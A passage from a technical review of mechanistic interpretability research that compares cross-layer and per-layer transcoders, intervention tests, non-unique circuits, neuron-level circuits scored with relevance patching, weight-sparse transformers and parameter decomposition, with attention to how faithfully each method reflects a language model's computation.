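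A higher replacement score doesn't always mean a more faithful graph. If a tenth of every node's input comes from errors, a path through two nodes keeps 81% of its influence, while a path through four keeps 66%. A CLT that skips a real step could therefore score better than a transcoder that includes it.

### Steps that a cross-layer feature can skip

The CLT graph for the Copenhagen analogy left out the exchange in which Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthen each other. A cross-layer feature's strength depends only on the residual stream at the layer where it reads. What it writes ten layers later is a fixed multiple of that strength, so nothing in between can change it. If the exchange also happens in the original model, the graph wrongly predicts that suppressing the Denmark features halfway through leaves the later Copenhagen activity unchanged.

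Lange and colleagues confirmed that training can produce this kind of error. When they trained a CLT on their two-step network with enough pressure towards sparsity, it never used a second-layer feature. Eight first-layer features acted as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly, and the CLT reconstructed both layers perfectly. Per-layer transcoders also reconstructed everything perfectly, but their second-layer features read e, f, g and h, as the real second layer does.

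The sparsity penalty helps explain the difference. CLT training penalises a feature according to the length of everything it writes, joined into one vector. If a feature writes a vector of length one to each of two layers, that length is √2, or about 1.41. Two separate features, each writing to one layer, would have a total length of 2. Over N layers, the lengths are √N for one feature and N for separate features. Once an early feature is active, letting it write to more layers therefore adds less to the penalty than using separate features, whether or not the original model does the work in separate steps.

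This theory predicts that CLTs will rely too much on early layers. In GPT-2 small, Lange and colleagues found that a CLT often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders had similar numbers throughout. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the contributions in the CLT graphs came from the first two layers. With per-layer transcoders, they were spread fairly evenly across layers. But the two tools for Gemma came from different developers, so other differences in training may partly explain the result.

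The choice of tool can change the explanation. Gemma 2 2B has memorised the MIT License, a common software licence, and predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". The graph from a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) suggests pure memorisation, because early features for particular tokens lead almost directly to the answer. The graph from per-layer transcoders also contains general features for lists of present-tense verbs.

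Lange and colleagues tested those verb features on new text and found that they fired on 11 of 20 prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing the features changed "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect in a made-up licence. This is good evidence that the features can affect the form of the verb, but it doesn't show how much they normally contribute to the memorised text. Lange and colleagues accept that the CLT might be right in this case and that the intermediate step might be an artifact of the per-layer transcoders.

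The most direct fix proposed is to penalise the length of each vector separately, which would remove the reduced penalty for writing to many layers. This fix was untested when proposed, but a reader who tried it on Qwen 3 reported little difference in how the active features were spread over the layers.

Another reader argued that unfaithfulness matters only when it leads to wrong predictions about unusual inputs. Lange and colleagues replied that two programs can multiply numbers by different methods and still get the same product every time. The reader's standard may be enough for predicting what a model will do, but it isn't enough for finding out whether the model reasoned its way to an answer or looked it up.

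### A memorised example that the model never memorised

Per-layer transcoders are not always faithful either. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal and preliminary note, trained transcoders to imitate a layer that computes the absolute value of each input separately:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ).

With varied data, the transcoder learned almost exactly these ReLU units. Olah then made 5% of the training examples identical, with the first three inputs equal to 1 and the rest 0. The transcoder learned a new feature that recognised this example and produced its whole output. Using one feature instead of three lowered the sparsity penalty. But the original layer processes this example like any other, so the transcoder had memorised an example that the layer had not.

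The transcoder and the original layer differ in how their outputs respond to small changes in the input. In a simplified version with invented numbers, the new feature's strength is ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2), and it adds that strength to each of the first three outputs. On the repeated example, its strength is 1 and all three outputs are correct. Raising x₁ by 0.1 would raise only the first output in the original layer, but it raises all three in the transcoder.

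Olah therefore tried adding a penalty on the difference between the two sets of slopes:

‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²,

where J is the Jacobian, the table of how much each output changes with each input. Computing the full tables would be very expensive, so in practice the method compares how the two layers respond to small changes in random directions. In the toy example, the penalty eliminated the memorised feature, though some of the remaining features were still slightly off. It may be harder to apply to real models. A transcoder could learn barely active features just to adjust its slopes, and if the original layer uses superposition, some of its own slopes are interference that nobody would want to copy.

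Shabalin and Piotrowski measured how well the slopes match in a real transcoder. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity between the two Jacobians was about 0.3, where 1 would be a perfect match. The features that closely resembled single neurons scored about 0.3 on their own, while the rest scored only about 0.05. Even if interference makes a perfect match undesirable, 0.3 is low. However, the measurement covers only small changes, and the researchers didn't test larger interventions on the features.

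In two public cross-layer transcoders (CLTs), the more a feature relied on writing to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. The researchers see this as a preliminary sign that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful. The evidence is indirect because a feature can represent something real without resembling a single neuron.

### What intervention tests establish

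High scores don't guarantee faithfulness, so the main evidence for a particular graph comes from changing features in the original model. The strength of that evidence depends on where researchers look for the effect.

Suppose feature A reads at layer 1, B at layer 3 and C at layer 8. According to the graph, A excites B, B excites C, and C promotes a token. To test this, researchers reverse the sign of A's strength and apply the change from layer 1 through layer 5. They calculate in advance what the MLP outputs in those layers would be with A's contribution reversed, hold the outputs at those values, and let the model run normally after layer 5.

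If A supplied 3 of B's total input of 5, reversing A lowers the total by 6, to −1, and B switches off. This would happen even if the CLT were completely unfaithful, because the graph's edge from A to B is what A writes multiplied by how B reads it, and the researchers have prevented the layers in between from responding. The test is informative only after layer 5, where the original MLP layers respond. If C weakens and the token becomes less likely, the experiment has confirmed an effect that the procedure didn't build in.

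Researchers hold the outputs fixed to avoid counting an effect twice. A cross-layer feature writes to many layers, and in the original model, part of what layer 3 computes may result from what layer 2 wrote. If researchers added the feature's change at every layer while the model runs, they could include that part both directly and through layer 3's own response. They could instead recalculate the other features after each layer, but they would use the replacement model to do so, so errors would build up and the procedure would test the original model less directly.

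A positive result is also weaker evidence when it depends on a large change to a feature. Setting a feature to zero often has little effect, so researchers use negative multiples of its strength or activate new features well above their usual level. In the graph for the acronym "DAG", setting the "say _A" feature to the negative of its usual strength hardly mattered, but setting it to five times that negative value did. Large changes may be necessary because a single feature often carries only part of a mechanism. Even so, an effect at an extreme strength doesn't show how much the feature does at its normal strength.

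The other choice is the layer where the intervention ends. Ameisen and colleagues typically tried several and reported the one with the largest effect. The largest of several results tends to look impressive even when some of the variation is chance. Choosing the strength and layer on some prompts and testing them on others would be more convincing. Both problems matter less for specific predictions, such as "Sacramento" in the Texas swap.

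The conclusion also depends on which values replace the neurons' own. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons in a small model that was answering questions about capitals. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. Replacing the selected neurons' values with those from other capital questions also had almost no effect, because their activity hardly changed from one question to the next. The zeroing result shows that the model's performance depended on these neurons being active, but there was no sign that they carried information about any particular country.

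A negative ablation result can also be misleading. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) reports that ablating a single CLT feature has no effect in most cases, because other features make up for its absence. In Gemma 2 2B, only about 185 features on average had any effect when ablated individually, but many of the rest may still take part in the computation.

### When several circuits explain the same behaviour

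Even if a circuit passes every test, a quite different circuit might pass them too. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such cases in networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One of these networks had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed whether exactly one of its two inputs was on.

Researchers found 85 circuits in this network that gave the right answer every time when run alone. When they interpreted each neuron as a logic gate, such as "both inputs are on", each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations on average. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that responded to interventions as each algorithm required. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 ways altogether.

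As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several tasks reduced the number, at least up to four tasks, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. This gives some hope for language models, which perform many tasks. But Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in just the final layers of a network that tells handwritten zeros from ones.

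Similar results have since appeared for language models. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) looks for pairs of circuits for the same task that share few connections but both perform nearly as well as the full model. According to Yavuz's summary, such circuits exist, including a very sparse one in which no single connection is essential.

Yavuz also tested pretrained models on questions with an intermediate step, such as getting from the Eiffel Tower to France and then to Paris. Copying in the values that 12 selected neurons had on a simpler question, whose answer is the intermediate step, usually made the model give that answer ("France") instead. Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. A few neurons were often enough to change the preferred answer, and in many cases two subsets with no neurons in common each changed it.

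| Model | Questions where the full group changed the answer | Of these, questions where separate subsets each did |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10 of 11 | 7 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 8 of 10 | 7 |

Separate subsets were more common when the model only weakly preferred the right answer, which makes sense because a weak preference takes less to overturn. Part of the effect was general disruption, since copying values from unrelated questions also weakened the right answer.

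Finding several circuits for one behaviour is a different problem from finding many interpretations of one circuit. A network may contain several mechanisms for the same behaviour, like the backup heads in GPT-2 small. In that case the circuits don't contradict each other, and a complete explanation would include all of them. The many interpretations of a single circuit are more troubling, because they are incompatible accounts of what the same neurons compute, and the usual tests can't distinguish between them.

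Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't settle which mechanism the model uses. Méloux and colleagues question whether an explanation should be rejected because it has one more node than a completely different one. They suggest that people who only want to predict or control a model may not need a unique explanation. But two explanations that agree on every tested input could still disagree on a new one, as the two-step and memorising networks do when a is 2.

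We may also learn little about a task from the circuit that is supposed to explain it. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found that circuits made of whole layers and heads were much the same for unrelated tasks, largely because they included the same MLP layers. Circuits made of neurons differed between tasks, but they also varied between examples of the same task.

### Training the parts to be faithful

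Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, try to train parts that are faithful to the model. They split the model's own weight matrices into many simple parts that add up to the original weights, instead of imitating an MLP layer with new features. Training favours splits in which only a few parts are needed on any given input. It should then be possible to remove the others, partly or completely and in any combination, without changing the output.

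The phrase "in any combination" matters because pieces can cancel each other out. Suppose three pieces contribute 5, 3 and −3 to an output of 5. Removing the last two together leaves the output at 5, so both seem unnecessary. Removing only the −3 changes the output to 8, which shows that the model was using both. There are too many combinations to try them all, so the method searches during training for those that change the output most. An explanation that depends on such a cancellation should fail this search.

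Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The pieces were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features, split less often into near-duplicates, and gave a better balance between sparsity and accuracy. The method also works on attention layers, where it found pieces that span several heads. The researchers then used what they had learned about the pieces to edit by hand how the model predicts emotions, and the model changed as they expected. A successful edit of the weights is strong evidence because it changes the original model rather than an imitation of it. But the model is tiny compared with Claude 3.5 Haiku, and a different set of pieces might also survive the search for damaging removals.

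## Whether neurons or sparse weights would serve as well

A learned dictionary takes a lot of compute to train, misses part of the model's activity, and sometimes contains steps that the model doesn't take. Doing without one would be simpler. Some researchers have gone back to the model's own neurons, some train models that have very few connections, and some split up the weights instead of the activity.

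### Counting the right neurons

Marks and colleagues compared SAE features with neurons on subject-verb agreement, counting each entry of a layer's output vector as a neuron. But an MLP layer's output matrix mixes the layer's neurons together to produce that vector. In Llama 3.1 8B, one neuron can write to all 4,096 entries of the output, so a step carried out by a single neuron can appear to involve thousands of units.

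Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, repeated the test on Llama 3.1 8B and measured each neuron just before the output matrix. For each type of sentence, they searched for a circuit using 300 pairs of prompts and tested it on 40 others. Circuits made of these neurons were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits made of output entries. SAE features still did somewhat better than these neurons when they scored all the units with integrated gradients.

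### A better way to score them

The rest of the gap closed when they switched to relevance patching (RelP), which Jafari, Eberle and colleagues introduced in *RelP* (2025). Like attribution patching, RelP needs only one backward pass, but it uses a different coefficient in place of the slope, which can be misleading wherever a function curves.

Llama's MLP layers, for example, use SiLU, a smooth relative of the ReLU. It computes x · σ(x), where σ(x) is between 0 and 1. At x = −1.28 the output is about −0.28, but the slope is zero, so a method based on slopes assigns no credit to the units that produced this output. RelP treats σ(x), which is about 0.22 here, as a constant. The function then multiplies its input by 0.22, which gives the full −0.28. RelP also holds attention weights and the divisors in layer normalisation constant, as attribution graphs do.

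Llama's neurons need one more correction because each neuron multiplies two numbers computed from the same input. Suppose these are 3x and x. At x = 2, their product, 3x², is 12. Its slope there is also 12, so multiplying the slope by the input gives 24, twice the right amount. RelP halves the slope at such products because otherwise a path's score would double every time the path went through an MLP layer.

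Jafari and colleagues checked RelP against exact patching on 100 prompts like the "Mary and John" sentences. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, RelP's scores correlated at 0.956 with the exact effects, compared with 0.006 for attribution patching. But the advantage depends on what researchers are scoring. Arora and colleagues used RelP to rank connections between whole heads and MLP layers in Llama 3.1. On the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, it averaged 0.08, the same as the best version of attribution patching.

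About 200 neurons, out of roughly 459,000 at each token position, gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness on the agreement sentences, so the neuron circuits were about as sparse as those made of SAE features. The result also held when the search used only one prompt from each pair, and it was similar in tests on Gemma 2 2B and 9B.

The ranking of the most important neurons may not depend much on using RelP. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) describes a circuit of 18 neurons in Pythia-1B, all of which ranked in the top 35 with either RelP or integrated gradients.

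The connections are much less sparse than the neurons. Arora and colleagues started from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons and had to keep about 100,000 edges, too many for anyone to read in a diagram, to reach a faithfulness of just over 80%.

A small circuit can also include parts that are hard to interpret. The researchers looked through a 500-neuron circuit for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars". One neuron in layer 17 responds to plural nouns in several languages, which makes sense for this task. Another, in layer 30, is positive on the English word "it" and negative on various Russian nouns and pronouns. The automatic description of a third mentions production processes in the chemical industry. These neurons can be positive or negative, and each sign has its own description, so the analysis already treats one neuron as two units.

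### The Dallas circuit in neurons

Arora and colleagues also asked the chat version of Llama for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Lindsey and colleagues had used transcoder features to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers the same question. Arora and colleagues excluded 12 neurons that are always active, then kept every neuron whose score was at least 0.5% of the combined logits of the five most likely tokens. This left 257 neurons, from which they picked by hand 23 whose descriptions seemed especially meaningful.

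The 23 neurons fell into six groups that matched the ones in Haiku: "Dallas", "Texas", "capital", "state", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Some of the matches are loose. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one of the three "say Austin" neurons responds to words ending in "un".

To test the groups, the researchers multiplied each group's activity by a factor between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups, all except "state", and the changes fitted the groups' labels. Suppressing "Texas", for example, made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing the activity of just one neuron from the "say a capital" group was enough to make the model answer with the state instead of the capital on most of 50 similar questions.

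Finding the same groups in a different model, without any learned features, is striking, but the researchers knew which groups to look for and left 234 of the 257 neurons out of their explanation. They also tested the groups by scaling up or reversing their existing activity, which is closer to the inhibition tests on Claude than to the more convincing swap that produced "Sacramento".

Their study of addition has a similar limitation. They found neurons that track each possible last digit of a sum by scoring every neuron against the known answers, which only works for properties that someone has already thought of.

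### Why transcoders won an earlier comparison

Ameisen and colleagues had compared neurons with transcoders a year earlier and found the transcoders clearly better on all their measures. In their baseline, they set every neuron whose activity was below a threshold to zero. To compare graphs, they chose the threshold at which the remaining neurons were about as interpretable as features from their smallest dictionaries.

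This method selects neurons by how active they are, while RelP selects them by how much they affect the answer. Suppose one neuron has an activity of 5 and no effect on the answer, and another has an activity of 1 and adds 2 to the correct answer's logit. An activity threshold of 2 would keep the first neuron and discard the second. Arora and colleagues also set the neurons outside a circuit to their average activity instead of zero, which preserves more of what the layer normally does.

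Ameisen and colleagues' test was also harder. The remaining neurons had to replace the MLP layers on ordinary text, whereas a circuit in the agreement test only has to preserve the choice between two verb forms. The two results are compatible, because a few hundred neurons could be enough for that choice even if no small set could replace the layers in general. Arora and colleagues point out that Ameisen and colleagues did not report a more direct comparison, which would trace the same attribution graphs with neurons in place of transcoder features.

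The neuron results show that researchers can find a sparse circuit without a learned dictionary. Using neurons also requires no extra training and leaves no error nodes in the MLP layers. But these results don't refute the claim that circuits need units with recognisable meanings. If anything, the Dallas example supports it, because the researchers made sense of the circuit by selecting neurons with readable descriptions and grouping them. A group of neurons that represents Texas serves the same purpose as a feature, which is itself a combination of neurons.

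Narrow tasks also hide some of the problems with neurons, as they did with attention heads. A neuron's unrelated meanings cause no trouble if they never come up in the test sentences. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, so they went on to automate grouping and describing them.

### Why language models prefer mixed neurons

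Another option is to train a model so that each neuron responds to only one feature. Bricken and colleagues tried this before they turned to SAEs. They gave up partly because of their example with one on-off neuron and four kinds of input, in which a neuron that responds to more than one kind gives a lower loss than a neuron that responds to only one.

The two losses are easy to derive. Call the four equally common kinds of input A, B, C and D. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's next token with certainty and has no loss. For the other three-quarters of the inputs, it has to guess between three tokens, which gives a loss of ln 3. The average is

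¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82.

If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and the loss is

ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

The mixed neuron's advantage grows with the number of kinds of input. If there are n kinds and the neuron fires for k of them, the loss is

(k/n) ln k + ((n − k)/n) ln(n − k),

which is lowest when k is half of n. With 100 kinds of input, a neuron that fires for one kind gives a loss of 4.55, and a neuron that fires for 50 gives 3.91. An on-off neuron provides the most information when it is on half the time, and training rewards this whether or not the 50 kinds have anything in common.

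Bricken and colleagues also trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This rules out superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic. The team concluded that changes to the architecture could not produce a fully monosemantic language model. SAEs can avoid polysemanticity because they minimise squared error, which doesn't necessarily favour polysemantic units.

### Models with very few connections

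Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, mainly limited the number of connections, whereas Bricken and colleagues had limited how many neurons could be active. Working at OpenAI, they trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They began with ordinary dense matrices and gradually reduced the number of weights they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. They also limited activity, though less strictly, leaving about a quarter of the activations at each point nonzero.

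They then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they trained a mask to remove as many nodes as possible while keeping the loss at a fixed target. Removing a node meant fixing its activity at its average. Each node is a single neuron, one entry of an attention head's query, key or value, or one point where a layer reads from or writes to an entry of the residual stream. An edge is a single nonzero weight.

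Circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Removing only a task's circuit sharply reduced performance on that task.

The circuit for closing strings has just 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another indicates which type it is. With simplified numbers, their activity looks like this:

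| Neuron | Opening double quote | Opening single quote | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quote detector | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Quote type | 1 | −1 | 0 |

An attention head in a later layer uses the detector as its key and the type as its value. Its query at the end of the string is always positive, so the head attends to the opening mark, wherever it is, and copies its type, 1 or −1, to the current position. The model then predicts a double quotation mark if the value is positive and a single one if it is negative.

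This circuit explains why the head attended where it did, which attribution graphs usually leave out. Its edges are weights of the model itself, so there is no substitute model to check against the original. The main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues are therefore optimistic that someone could have understood the circuit without choosing a task first.

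A second circuit determines whether a list should end with one closing bracket or two. One head averages a signal for opening brackets over all earlier tokens, and a later head applies a threshold to this average. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. Two opening brackets in ten tokens give an average of 0.2, so the model treats the list as nested. If the list grows to 20 tokens without another opening bracket, the average falls to 0.1, and the model should mistake it for a flat list.

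Gao and colleagues confirmed that the model fails on long nested lists in this way. They could also make it close a flat list with two brackets by putting an unmatched opening bracket in an earlier comment. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long nested lists, so the researchers learned something about those models from the sparse circuit without analyzing their internals. This circuit is harder to isolate, however. Its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the simplified account leaves out dozens of other nodes.

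### What sparse weights cost

The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability. For a model of a given size, sparser weights give smaller circuits but worse predictions. A wider model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and better predictions, but Gao and colleagues could not keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A year later, the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still calls this a challenge. Gao and colleagues don't expect anyone to train a leading model this way.

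Researchers have also tried to use sparse models to explain existing dense ones. In this preliminary work, they trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned maps called bridges that translate between the two models' activity. They changed the quote-type signal in the sparse model from double to single and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a smaller effect. Because the sparse model in this case is an imitation, it may not faithfully reflect how the dense model works, which is also a concern with transcoders.

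Faithfulness is disputed even for a sparse model's own circuits. The post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* replicates the main results but presents evidence that the pruned circuits don't reflect what the model computes. The circuit uses the model's own weights, but a mask selects which ones to include, and the selected subset could get the right answer in a different way from the full model.

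Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied individual weights without first choosing a task or a circuit. They set one weight at a time to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short program to predict where the weight matters. In a story model, for example, one weight matters around words like "called" and "shouted".

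To pass, a program had to pick out no more than half of all token positions. Restoring the weight only at those positions had to undo at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else had to undo no more than 25%. The table shows the share of nonzero MLP weights with a program that passed reliably on new text.

| Model | Weights with a reliable description |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse code model | 15% |
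| Sparse model trained on children's stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 0.4% |

Sparse training helps, but most of the remaining weights still have no short description that works across ordinary text. Requiring such a description may be too strict for some of them, since a weight can have a clear role that is hard to write as a program about nearby tokens.

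### How far this answers the argument for mixed neurons

In the one-neuron calculation, neurons are scarce. Gao and colleagues instead limited the number of connections, or nonzero weights, and could add neurons without increasing it. A neuron that fires for both A and B needs four connections, two incoming for the two kinds of input and two outgoing for the two tokens. Two clean neurons, one for A and one for B, also need four connections in total. But they let the model predict the right token for A and for B with certainty, so it has to guess only between C and D. The average loss is then ½ ln 2, or about 0.35, which is half the loss with the shared neuron.

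This suggests why limiting weights could work better than limiting activity. The post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* adds that setting most weights to zero guarantees sparse interactions with no interference weights.

But the sparse models don't disprove Bricken and colleagues' stronger claim, that no language model can be fully monosemantic, because they aren't fully monosemantic themselves. Some nodes in the string circuit also respond to other things in ordinary code. In more complex tasks, single concepts are often spread over several nodes that also do other jobs. Gao and colleagues think a little superposition may always be useful to a model, or that much wider models might remove it. Architecture can still make small models far more readable than the 2023 argument suggested, though such models need far more compute.

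### Splitting the weights of an ordinary model

Bushnaq and colleagues used parameter decomposition to split the weights of a four-layer language model into simple parts, each of which reads one direction and writes another. An earlier version of the method, in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025), tested which parts were unnecessary by removing random combinations of them instead of searching for the most damaging combinations. That paper worked mainly with toy models.

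In the language model, Bushnaq and colleagues found about 10,000 parts in use, and the model needed an average of 205 at each token. The number in use hardly changed when they allowed up to eight times as many parts, whereas transcoders use nearly all the features they are given. This stability is some evidence that the method finds divisions that exist in the model itself.

Their most instructive circuit explains why the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "The princess lost". One path carries the information that a princess is female from "princess" to "lost" through an attention layer. Another path responds to the verb and promotes pronouns in general. With a common kind of pruning, which tests only whether the remaining parts give the right answer, a circuit of six parts is enough and even raises the probability of "her" to 0.895.

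But when the researchers restored the supposedly unnecessary parts in the most damaging combination, the probability fell below 0.0005. The six parts promote "her" without suppressing other possible answers. A circuit that keeps the probability at 0.443 under this test needs 150 parts. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that the same problem affects much circuit research, since most searches don't look for damaging combinations. If they are right, the small circuits of neurons, features and sparse weights may all leave out much of what the model does.

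Some parts have mixed meanings. One that carries the information about gender also responds to scientific text and other unrelated contexts. The researchers interpreted only the main paths through the 150 parts.

The researchers edited the model by hand to make it complete emoticons with a surprised face, but ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same change with fewer side effects. They also say they picked a favourable case for the hand edit.

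The decomposition is also still fairly rough. With only the parts that the method marked as necessary, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after roughly a tenth of its training. A short search for damaging combinations of the other parts found some whose removal changed the output moderately, but a search 16 times as long found some whose removal destroyed it.
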